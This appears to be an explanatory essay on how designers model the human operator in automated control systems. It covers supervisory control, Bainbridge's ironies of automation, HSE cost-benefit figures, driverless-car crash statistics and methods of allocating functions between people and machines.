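# Modelling the human operator in the design and costing of automated control systems

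## What an automated control system asks of its operator

An automated control system measures a process and acts on it without a person making each adjustment. Such systems run power stations, chemical plants, aircraft, ships and a growing share of a car's functions. Nearly all of them still have an operator, the person responsible for running the system, watching it or taking over from it. Designers therefore have to make assumptions about how often the operator will notice a fault, how fast they will act, what they will get wrong, and what they will cost to train and employ. Modelling the human operator means stating these assumptions explicitly so that other people can check them and use them in calculations. A designer who leaves the operator out is still making an assumption, usually that the operator will do the job perfectly or that it won't matter much if they don't.

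### The feedback loop

The household thermostat is the standard example of automatic control. Someone sets it to a target temperature, called the setpoint, of 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the setpoint and switches on the boiler if the room is too cold. As the room warms, the reading rises and the thermostat switches the boiler off. Engineers call this a closed loop because each part affects the next and the last affects the first. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online textbook on control engineering, divides the loop into sensing, computation and actuation. Actuation is the part that physically does something, in this case the boiler.

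A boiler on a timer has no such loop. It runs from six until eight however cold the night is, because nothing feeds the room temperature back to the switch. Engineers call this open-loop control. The thermostat does better because it corrects for things nobody predicted, such as an open window or a sudden frost. But feedback has drawbacks, which FBSwiki says include instability, where a badly designed loop can make the system oscillate instead of settling, and sensor errors that can affect how the whole system behaves.

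A person can be the sensor, the computer or the actuator in a control loop. Before thermostats, someone who felt cold and put more coal on the fire was all three.

### From manual to supervisory control

For a long time, designers of aircraft and industrial plant could assume manual control, in which the operator watched a dial, moved a lever and watched the dial again. In 1983 the US National Research Council brought nine specialists together to discuss what was replacing it. Their report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), explains that the operator of an older system was an active part of the control loop and had to act from moment to moment, whereas in newer systems a computer closes the loop and the operator sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes now and then. This is called supervisory control, by analogy with an office supervisor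 who gives general instructions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

Under Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition, the computer must close a control loop itself, taking in new information and acting on it with only general authorisation from the operator. Their looser definition also includes a computer that only turns data into a readable display, or expands a short command into many detailed actions, without checking the results. The operator may not be able to tell which kind of computer they have, because in both cases they see and act only through it.

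A lift is a simple example of supervisory control. The doors close automatically, but an attendant who sees a passenger hurrying over can press a button to reopen them. The "computer" here is just a few relays. In a large system, the operator works through one computer that handles displays, advice and commands, and passes instructions to many others, each running its own control loop. One person can then be responsible for far more equipment than anyone could control by hand, but cannot be aware of everything it is doing.

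Most real systems fall between fully manual and fully automatic. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives cruise control as a simple example. The driver can hold the speed without help, but hands that task to the car and keeps the steering. The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analysis, decision and action the machine does. Function allocation, the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines, sets that degree.

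The same report traces the shift in air defence. Gun crews found their targets by eye and ear and fired on whatever threatened them. By the early 1980s, the Patriot missile system had some of the decision-making logic built into the weapon, and in both Gulf wars Patriot units engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored. The interceptions succeeded, but Hawley and colleagues also describe an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they attribute to the system misclassifying what it was tracking. The operators had gone from fighting one target at a time to managing a pool of resources, and their job now included catching misclassified tracks.

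### What remains for people

A householder with a thermostat has most of the duties of a control-room operator. They set the goal by choosing the temperature, monitor the system by noticing when the house feels oddly cold, and adjust it by turning the dial up a degree. If the boiler won't shut off, they turn it off at the switch. This is takeover, the transfer of control from the automation to the operator. They also arrange maintenance by having the boiler serviced once a year.

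Sheridan and Hennessy arrange the industrial version of this as a cycle of five steps:

1. Planning what the computer should do, and when the process should start and stop.
2. Instructing the computer, by programming the plan into it.
3. Monitoring the automatic operation and making small changes to setpoints.
4. Intervening, which means breaking into the automatic loop to stop a task, deal with an emergency by hand or carry out repairs.
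5. Learning from what happened, so as to plan better.

The steps run at very different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting affect each other almost immediately. An intervention usually leads to new instructions for the computer, but this takes longer. Lessons take the longest to reach the next plan. In *Automation*, a later short essay, Sheridan separates diagnosing a problem from the intervention that follows, which makes six steps. This separation is useful to anyone building a model, because diagnosing a problem and fixing it take different skills and different amounts of time.

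The operator's share of each step depends on what the process is doing. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish starting and stopping, normal running, managing faults, and standing idle for maintenance or lack of demand, and they mark monitoring as relevant in all four. Within a single plant, the division can also vary with the severity of the fault. In the nuclear power stations they describe, extreme abnormalities trigger the main safety systems electronically, and the operators then take the follow-up actions. The operators handle less threatening failures entirely themselves.

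Maintenance is easy to forget because it often happens out of sight of the control room. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) quotes a 1975 observation by Bibby and colleagues that even electric power networks, which were already highly automated, needed people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. Bainbridge reduces the job in the control room to monitoring the automation and, when it goes wrong, either taking over or calling someone more experienced. She argues more broadly that a more advanced control system may make its operator's contribution more crucial.

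### Putting the operator into a design

An operator model is any explicit description, verbal or mathematical, of what the operator will do, how fast, and with what errors. It differs from the operator's own mental model, which is the picture of the plant that a person carries in their head. A designer can use an operator model to decide how many people a control room needs. Sheridan and Hennessy describe this as an iterative process. Someone proposes a staffing level, and a task analysis shows whether that many people could do the work. If they could not, either the number or the control room has to change.

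The simplest operator model is a single number. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a widely applicable one. According to HSE's *Control systems*, an operator who has to act for a safety function to work is part of the safety system, and in a well-designed system engineers typically assume that this operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. If a plant needs the operator to prevent an accident once every ten years, and the operator fails one time in ten, an accident will happen about once a century. The assumed failure rate is the same for a fresh operator and a tired one. It is also high, and HSE expects the operator to contribute significantly to the chance that the safety function fails. A specialist from HSE's laboratory reported that many petrochemical processes rely on operators to carry out critical control tasks (HSL,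 2016).

Richer models exist and will matter later, but none is general-purpose. In 1984 Sheridan and Hennessy found that nobody had applied any available model of supervisory behaviour to more than one mode of operation, so a model of fault management, for example, was no help with start-up. Sheridan compares trying to model supervision as a whole to trying to model "management", and recommends modelling the components instead.

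Two kinds of error matter in watching for faults. A miss is a failure to report a real fault, and a false alarm is a report of a fault that isn't there. Both terms apply to people and to equipment, so the two can be compared directly. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a method for choosing between them on this basis. The designer needs each candidate's probability of a miss and of a false alarm, the costs of wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones, and the probability that a fault occurs.

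### Putting the operator into a cost-benefit assessment

A cost-benefit assessment compares options by expressing all their costs and benefits in one unit, usually money. The operator can be a source of both.

Misses affect the benefits through the accident rate. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The estimated chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 each year over the plant's 25-year life. At the 2003 values that HSE attached to deaths and injuries, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. Under British law, a company is expected to spend more than the benefit on safety, up to the point where the cost is grossly disproportionate. If that point is set at ten times the benefit, which is a generous multiple, the company would be expected to spend at most about £93,000.

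The example takes the accident rate as given. But suppose an explosion at this plant can happen only if an operator fails to prevent it, and the estimated rate assumes that the operator fails one time in ten. If the true figure is one in five, an explosion is twice as likely, the benefit of eliminating it doubles to about £18,600, and the ceiling rises to about £186,000. A safety device costing £150,000 would look too expensive under the first assumption but reasonable under the second.

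The operator is an expense for as long as the system runs. Life-cycle cost means all the costs of a system from design to disposal, including staff, training and maintenance. The US Government Accountability Office's *Including All Costs in a Life Cycle Cost Estimate* calls for counting all the labour and material needed to develop, produce, operate, maintain and dispose of a system, whoever pays, and for documenting and justifying any exclusions. Designers can use the estimate to compare designs. An automatic valve that is expensive to buy may save money over thirty years if it removes an operator's post from every shift, but if the post turns out to be necessary anyway, the owner pays for both.

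HSE's principles for these assessments likewise count the additional human resources a safety measure requires as an input, alongside physical and financial resources. Its checklist includes operation, training and extra maintenance among the appropriate costs. In American defence procurement, the Defense Acquisition University's *Human Systems Integration (HSI)* treats people as one of the three major elements of any system, with hardware and software, and links integrating them into the design to a lower total cost of ownership.

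### A hypothetical plant

Some simple numbers will make the comparisons easier to follow. Imagine a plant in which a dangerous pressure fault may occur in any hour of running. Either an automatic alarm or an operator could watch for it. A missed fault costs $1,000,000, whoever missed it, and a false alarm costs $1,000. The two watchers perform like this:

| | Automatic alarm | Operator |
|---|---|---|
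| Share of real faults missed | 5% | 20% |
| Share of fault-free hours with a false alarm | 5% | 1% |

All of these figures are invented, mainly to keep the arithmetic easy.

Over 100 faults, the alarm would miss 5 on average, at a cost of $5 million, and the operator would miss 20, at a cost of $20 million. Over 1,000 hours with no fault, the alarm would sound falsely about 50 times, at a cost of $50,000, and the operator would raise 10 false alarms, at a cost of $10,000. Which of them loses less money depends on how often the fault occurs. The table doesn't include that or the operator's wages.

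A designer at this plant could enter a fixed 20% for the operator's misses or leave the operator out of the calculation altogether. Both options treat the operator as a minor component, assuming that the operator's performance and cost are either small enough to ignore or stable enough to enter as a constant. The dispute is over when, if ever, that assumption is justified.

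## Deciding whether the operator can be treated as a minor component

At the hypothetical plant, we can calculate the most that an operator could matter. If only the operator is monitoring for pressure faults, a perfect operator catches all of 100 faults and a useless one misses them all, a difference of $100 million. If the automatic alarm catches 95 of those faults and the operator only has to spot the other 5, even a perfect operator saves at most $5 million. If the vessel bursts two seconds after a fault begins, the operator can't save anything, so a miss rate of 20% costs the same as one of 90%.

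The classic argument against treating the operator as a minor component comes from Bainbridge, a psychologist whose 1983 paper dealt mainly with process plants.

### Bainbridge's argument, step by step

Bainbridge first argues that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She is answering a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient and wants to get rid of them. She gives no figures. People had collected some, she explains, but were reluctant to publish them because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and people may disagree about where an error came from. Readers therefore have to take her word for the claim, though it is not a surprising one.

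Designers can only automate the tasks they know how to automate, and the operator keeps the rest. This claim rests on reasoning alone and is close to true by definition. The remaining tasks may have little in common except that nobody could automate them, so the operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties that nobody planned as a job.

The third step concerns skill, and here Bainbridge has data. In several studies, experienced process operators moved a plant's output smoothly and quickly from one steady level to another with very few adjustments, while under inexperienced operators the output swung back and forth around the target. Bainbridge adds that physical skills fade without use, and concludes that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like a novice. The studies show the gap between novices and experts, but she cites none that followed the same people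 from manual control into monitoring, so the fading is a plausible assumption. She also reasons that operators tend to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which calls for more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge's earlier research had found that people controlling a process by hand keep in mind predictions and decisions they have already worked out, rather than raw readings, and that these take time to build up. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge infers that someone who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry, without this preparation, must act on very little information. She makes a similar argument about general knowledge of the plant, which people recall less easily the less they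 use it. She also reports a concern that the operators of 1983 were relying on skills they had gained from manual control, which the next generation would not have.

Bainbridge cites laboratory experiments on attention to argue that nobody can effectively monitor a display on which little changes for more than about half an hour, even though monitoring seems to need less skill. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

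Bainbridge's boldest claim is that the human monitor's task is impossible. Designers install a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster and more precisely than a person, so the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. She offers no data for this, and her reasoning has a gap, because judging a result is often easier than producing it. An operator who couldn't calculate the best valve setting can still see that a tank is overflowing. Bainbridge partly allows for this when she says the operator can judge whether the computer's decisions are broadly acceptable. But a bad result may become visible too late, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it.

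A Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust, until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft spiralled into a dive, and the pilots regained control with seconds to spare. Strauch (2017) compares this accident and many others with Bainbridge's predictions in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

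Bainbridge concludes from her earlier steps that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work, while operators of a very reliable plant get almost none. She qualifies this conclusion with "perhaps" and supports it only by reasoning. She also points out that such training is difficult because a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Training for unknown faults therefore has to teach general strategies, and she thinks it odd to drill people in following procedures and then rely on their intelligence in situations the procedures don't cover.

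The operator's cost, like their performance, may not stay constant. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual. She also describes workers who had lost the skilled part of their job and insisted on high pay as the remaining sign of their status. A preliminary study she cites found that operators reported more stress and poorer health where the process was hard to control and the information about it lacked coherence. Poor health and low job satisfaction lead to absenteeism, which costs the employer money. The plant is an anecdote and the study found only correlations, but they suggest that costing the operator as a fixed wage bill can leave out some of the expense.

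### The case for removing the operator

Bainbridge thinks some jobs should not go to people. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, she says a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically.

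The general record of automation is also better than a list of accidents suggests. Lee and Seppelt's handbook chapter, *Human Factors in Automation Design*, is mostly about what goes wrong, but they accept that automation often improves efficiency and safety, and their examples include shorter flights, lower fuel use and smaller ship crews. When Bainbridge was writing, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. Strauch notes that by 2017 the country had gone four years without a fatal commercial jet accident, although airlines had replaced almost their whole fleets with more automated aircraft since Bainbridge wrote. Strauch also credits better procedures, oversight and training for the improvement, and the more automated aircraft still had pilots.

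Driverless cars are a more direct test. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers, *Safety Impact*. It reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. According to the comparison, they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo takes the human rate from police records for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for the roughly 32% that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% would be about 74%.

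These figures come from the company that makes the product, but insurers have checked the claim independently. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used crash reports that US regulators require from companies running automated vehicles. Those reports include scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable. Of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024, they judged 159 reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver on board.

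Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas drove 222 billion miles and had 4.06 crashes per million. The driverless rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. It was lower in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and about equal to the human rate in Austin, where the figure is based on only two crashes.

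The two analyses agree on the direction but not on the size, and San Francisco shows how much depends on the choice of human benchmark:

| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |

The human rate in the first row is more than five times the one in the second. Teoh and colleagues counted the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported injuries, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busier streets where its cars drive. Even when the higher rate for Waymo's cars is compared with the lower human rate, the driverless cars' rate is 47% lower. This comparison is crude because the definitions don't match, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to the benchmark.

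Another reason for caution is that 31 of the 64 driverless cars in the reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much this matters by comparing crashes of similar severity. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between human and driverless crashes. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

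Critics have also objected, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data partly address the point about old cars. By Waymo's account of a study with the insurer Swiss Re, its cars produced 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over about 25 million miles than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving models from 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Both averages still include distracted and drunk drivers. That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to replace the drivers now on the road, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver.

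Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo's fatal crash rate with that of human drivers yet. Human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the fact that the insurers' study found none tells us little. Waymo says its mileage is still too small for a separate result on fatal crashes. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes one death, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle.

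The results are strong evidence that a machine can do better without a person at the controls, at least on city streets and for one company. No other company publishes enough mileage for the same calculation. The results don't contradict Bainbridge, because neither group of cars had the kind of operator she was writing about. One group had no driver to take over, and the other had drivers doing most of the work themselves. A car can also usually stop by the roadside, which an aircraft can't. People still have a part in Waymo's service. Remote staff advise the cars in unusual situations, and in May 2026 the company suspended freeway trips while it worked on how the cars handled construction sites.

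### Whether better feedback would solve the problem

Partial automation may cause trouble even where full automation and manual control both work. Norman made this case about aviation in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990). He argued that the automation of the day could take over work that people used to do, but could not handle every abnormality or give the crew the continual comment that human colleagues give each other without thinking about it. His remedy was to make the automation either less intelligent or more so. In the meantime, he wanted designers to assume that errors will happen and to keep the operator continually informed.

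The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty fits his diagnosis. Lee and Seppelt recount that the ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system fell back on estimating the position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours, the electronic chart showed the ship on course while the ship drifted miles away. The crew trusted the chart over lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water. Automation can also remove feedback in less obvious ways. When paper mills moved their operators from the factory floor into control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many had relied on.

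The disagreement affects costing because a clearer display or a warning sound is usually cheaper than years of extra training. Three landing accidents that Strauch describes suggest that poor feedback is only part of the problem, so a designer who fixes the display may still be unable to treat the operator as a constant. In each accident, the airline crew left their speed to an automatic throttle and failed to notice that it was no longer holding the speed they had chosen. In 1984, an aircraft landed 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway. In 2009, another slowed from 144 knots to 107 and crashed short of Amsterdam. In 2013, a Boeing 777 hit the edge of the runway at San Francisco about 20 knots too slow.

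On the 777, only a small visual cue, with no sound, showed that the throttle had changed mode. A clear warning might well have saved the flight, which supports Norman. But the airline also told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying, so the pilots responding to a warning would have been short of practice, which supports Bainbridge. Norman and Bainbridge agree that standing by is dangerous. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman rejected the rule that a trained driver must sit ready to take over, because after hundreds of uneventful hours the driver will have learned to be complacent.

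### What remained unresolved, and a complaint about the whole field

Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that the problems Bainbridge described were still occurring more than thirty years later. On one cruise ship, the captain entered unsuitable settings into the automatic navigation system and left the bridge. The ship's turns alarmed the officer on watch, who switched to manual steering and made them worse, as Bainbridge had warned an out-of-practice operator might. The ship heeled over by 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. In 2010, controllers of an oil pipeline in Michigan misread the alarms from a rupture for 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps. The supervisors they called in also misread the alarms. The clean-up cost more than $1 billion.

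Bainbridge had cited no specific accidents, so these cases add evidence. But investigators write reports about failures, and nobody compiles similar records of the times when an operator noticed something odd and corrected it. The cases therefore show that Bainbridge's mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Strauch attributes their persistence largely to money. Training costs an airline money and brings in no revenue, so airlines have little reason to provide more than regulators require. He doubts that the problems will go away while designers can't guarantee a system free of surprises.

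In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines. They say it has treated people as machine parts since at least 1951, and as poor ones because their performance varies. Its standard remedies are training, procedures, design and automation, all of which aim to reduce the variation. Hollnagel and Dekker think this is a mistake, because real work never quite matches what the designer imagined and people make up the difference by adapting. They cite a study of operating theatres where a new patient monitor didn't suit heart surgery. Before each operation, the staff went through an elaborate routine to rearrange its display into what they came to call the "normal" screen, work that a designer counting errors would have missed.

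This is a problem for operator models as well as for designers who leave the operator out. HSE's assumption that an operator fails one time in ten covers failures to act when called on, but not the trouble operators prevent beforehand by adapting. Adapting can also do harm, as it did when the officer took over the cruise ship's steering. Hollnagel and Dekker give examples but no measurements, so a designer can't tell from their paper how often adapting helps and how often it does harm.

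### A four-part test

Bainbridge lists the considerations that should decide a particular case, including how fast the process changes and fails, how variable the product and surroundings are, and how simple and cheap the process is to shut down. With Hollnagel and Dekker's point added, these reduce to four questions. A designer should ask them about each function separately, because the answers can differ within one plant.

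1. How fast does the failure develop? If it takes a few seconds, only an automatic response will do. If the process can safely wait several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. In between, Bainbridge thinks well-drilled reactions can buy time, but they need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and the owner has to pay for it.
2. What does a safe stop cost? If it is simple and cheap, the equipment should stop by itself. If the process has no safe stopped state, someone or something has to keep it stable.
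3. How novel could the failure be? Designers can automate the response to failures they have foreseen, or to any failure that shows up clearly in something the equipment measures. Anything else needs a person who understands the process.
4. What else does the operator do? Automating one response leaves start-up, maintenance and all the small corrections that nobody wrote down.

The operator is a minor component in a function if the equipment can handle the response by itself, surprises are unlikely, and the outcome doesn't depend on the operator's other work. If any of those conditions fails, the calculation needs an operator model.

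A designer can leave the operator out of the estimate for a reactor trip, the automatic emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The failure can be too fast for anyone to help. Shutting down is expensive in lost electricity, but it can be done at once and is far cheaper than letting the failure continue. Novelty matters less than usual, because the trip responds to a measurement going out of bounds, whatever the cause. The estimate for the whole accident still has to include the operator, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the shutdown and people may have to manage the cooling for hours. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor tripped within seconds, and the operators made their errors afterwards.

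An aircraft in flight fails almost every part of the test. It can't stop safely in the air, so Bainbridge uses it as her example of a process that someone must stabilise. Failures can develop in seconds or build up over a long time, as the 747's did, and they can be very confusing. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic and set off several alarms at once. The crew couldn't work out the cause, and everyone on board died. That accident shows how badly a pilot can handle a novel failure, which is a reason to model the pilot carefully rather than as a constant. Pilots also deal with air traffic control, the weather and changes of route, so a design that removed them would need another way to do that work.

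In a batch process, such as making a chemical one vessel at a time, the operator's importance can change as the batch goes on. Temperature and pressure have to follow a planned path, and Bainbridge points out that a reading can be right at one stage and wrong at another, so whoever monitors it needs special training or a special display. Early on, stopping may waste only the ingredients. Once a reaction is producing its own heat, switching off the equipment may not stop it, and the time available to act can shrink from an hour to a few minutes. New recipes and uneven raw materials bring unfamiliar faults, and the operator may be loading ingredients or taking samples when one begins. An automatic stop could make the operator's miss rate almost irrelevant early in the batch but leave it decisive later, so a designer who entered a single 20% for the whole batch would need a separate estimate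 for the later stage.

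## Dividing the work between person and machine

When the pressure alarm at the hypothetical plant sounds, an operator, a machine, or the two together must work out whether the pressure is really rising, decide whether to shut the plant down, and close the feed valve. Designers have four well-known procedures for function allocation, and each gives a different answer for this task.

### Comparing abilities

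The oldest procedure gives each function to whoever does it better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that listed what people and machines were each good at. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce its eleven entries, which amount to this:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
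|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns in light or sound | Routine, repetitive work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
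| Judgement | |

Taken literally, the Fitts list gives the operator the job of telling a real pressure alarm from a false one, which takes judgement, and leaves closing the valve to a motor, because that takes speed and force.

The list treats the operator's abilities as fixed. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, objects that people tire and work under time pressure, so someone who outperforms the machine at noon may not do so at four in the morning. He also cites Sheridan's complaint that using the list properly requires data about the particular setting, which mostly don't exist. A designer would need to know, for example, how often a particular operator will misjudge a particular alarm, not just that people have better judgement. Fitts and his co-authors had asked for a research programme to collect such data, but according to Jamieson and Skraaning, the data were still missing in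 1985.

### Automating whatever can be automated

Under leftover allocation, designers automate every function they can and give the operator the rest. A pressure switch wired to the valve can handle the whole alarm response, so designers automate it. The switch will also shut the plant down on every false alarm. The operator must then find out what happened and restart the plant, and must also notice if the switch has stuck.

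The duties left over for the operator are the arbitrary collection that Bainbridge complained about. The procedure contains no operator model, and designers who use it assume that a person can do these duties, however badly they fit together.

### Choosing the cheaper

Economic allocation gives a function to the operator if automating it would cost more than paying a person to do it. The US Navy looked into turning this into a formula in the 1960s. Connelly (1966), in *The Feasibility of Deriving a Cost/Effectiveness Formula for Man/Machine Function Allocation*, started from a simple sum:

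Cost of a function = cost of equipment + cost of personnel

For each position that contributes to the function, the personnel cost is:

(L ÷ D) × T × R

L is the life of the system in years and D is how long one person stays in the job, so L ÷ D is the number of people who will hold the position in turn. T is the share of their working time that the function takes. R is what one person costs up to the end of that posting, including recruitment, training, pay, travel and general support such as medical care. Connelly found that training caused most of the difference in cost between one naval trade and another. She had to leave out on-the-job training because nobody could yet quantify it.

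To illustrate the formula with more invented numbers, suppose the plant will run for 20 years and each operator stays for five, so four people hold each position in turn. If a false alarm sounds in 5% of hours and takes 24 minutes to check, checking takes 2% of an operator's time. If an operator costs $500,000 over five years, the checking costs 4 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $40,000, per position. Covering every hour of the week takes about five positions, so the total is about $200,000. If an automatic shutdown system costs $300,000 to buy and maintain over the same 20 years, the operator is cheaper and is assigned the whole task.

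The 2% is the weak point, because the owner can't hire 2% of a person. If the plant needs operators for other work anyway, having them respond to the alarm adds almost nothing to the wage bill. If they are there only for the alarm, responding to it costs the full $10 million. Connelly recognized this problem, writing that nobody had settled how to divide the cost of a sailor's career among the systems he worked on, and that personnel costs for a single function would not mean much until somebody did. She still judged the available cost measures adequate, because the Navy had the data to calculate nearly every term, but that judgment seems generous.

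She was much less satisfied with the other half of the calculation, because she found no adequate measure of variable effectiveness, meaning how much better one arrangement performs than another. Even where separate data existed for people and equipment, no one knew how to combine them. Dividing effectiveness by cost wouldn't help either, since an option that costs $5,000 and scores 0.3 has the same ratio as one that costs $15,000 and scores 0.9.

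Her fallback was to fix a minimum standard and choose the cheapest option that meets it. This ignores any performance above the minimum, so the choice of standard largely determines the decision. In watching for pressure faults, for example, the automatic alarm misses 5% and the operator misses 20%. If the standard is to catch three faults in four, both pass and the cheaper one is chosen, even though the operator would miss 15 more faults in every 100, at a cost of $15 million. If the standard is nine in ten, the operator fails and the alarm is chosen whatever its price.

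Connelly concluded that a formula was feasible, but advised against general use until someone had tested it. She and a colleague, Willis, published a fuller method in 1969. Price and Pulliam reviewed this and other methods in the early 1980s in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*. They found that most had either never reached a usable form or relied on large bodies of data that didn't exist.

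### Letting the task change hands

The three procedures described so far fix the division of work once, at the design stage. Dynamic allocation lets a function move between person and machine while the system is running. In Inagaki's example, pilots steer by hand during take-off, give the climb to the automation, hand over everything in the cruise and take some of it back for the landing. If functions move according to set criteria, such as the operator's workload, Inagaki calls the allocation adaptive.

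At the plant, the operator might respond to the alarm during steady running, while the machine takes over whenever the operator is loading ingredients or hasn't reacted within a minute. This procedure assumes that the operator's capacity varies and that the equipment can tell when it has run out. Inagaki describes three ways of telling:

- A critical event, such as an emergency, can trigger the switch. This is the easiest to build, but the same event may overload one operator and hardly trouble another.
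- Sensors can estimate workload from signs such as heart rate or the size of the pupils. This suits the individual, but the reading may come after the help was needed, and some people will object to wearing sensors all day.
- A model can predict overload before it happens, if anyone has a good enough model.

Someone also has to decide when to switch. Leaving this to the operator has drawbacks. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's observation that a person with enough attention to spare for instructing an aid could probably do the task without it, and cites an experiment in which tired people were less likely to turn the automation on when they were supposed to. Computers fail too, so if the computer decides, the operator has to watch for bad handovers as well as abnormal pressures. Inagaki doesn't think argument alone can settle who should decide, and wants experiments and mathematical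 models for each case.

### Whether a task stays the same when it moves

All four procedures treat the alarm response as a self-contained task that a designer can assign to either the operator or the machine. The best-known objection to function allocation is that work doesn't divide into self-contained tasks.

Jordan made an early version of this objection in 1963. De Winter and Dodou report that he accepted the facts in the Fitts lists but rejected the comparison between people and machines. He argued that to compare the two, a designer has to describe the person in the terms used for machines, and a better machine could do anything described that way. Designers who use the method therefore tend to leave people out. Fitts had made much the same point in 1962, when he wrote that if we understood how people perform a function, we could presumably build a device to perform it. Jordan wanted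 designers to treat people and machines as complementary.

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that asking whether a person or a machine should do each task can't work, even with good numbers, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills. They would rather ask how to make people and machines work together.

In the pressure alarm example, an operator who closes the valve by hand watches the gauge while doing it, and over the years learns what an ordinary rise in pressure looks like. If a motor closes the valve, the operator loses that practice and gains new tasks, such as checking that the valve has closed and deciding when to override it. Subtracting the time spent turning the wheel from the old 24 minutes therefore doesn't give the new workload. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* provides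 some experimental support for this. In that study of 30 participants, automating the execution of a task helped in normal running but made recovery worse when the automation failed.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good scientific theory, arguing that it is simple, plausible and broadly right about what people have automated, which is mostly routine work. They point out that the 1951 report warned about monitoring, takeover and fading skill three decades before Bainbridge did. They also complain that theories of complementarity don't help anyone decide whether to automate a given function, and are hard to prove wrong.

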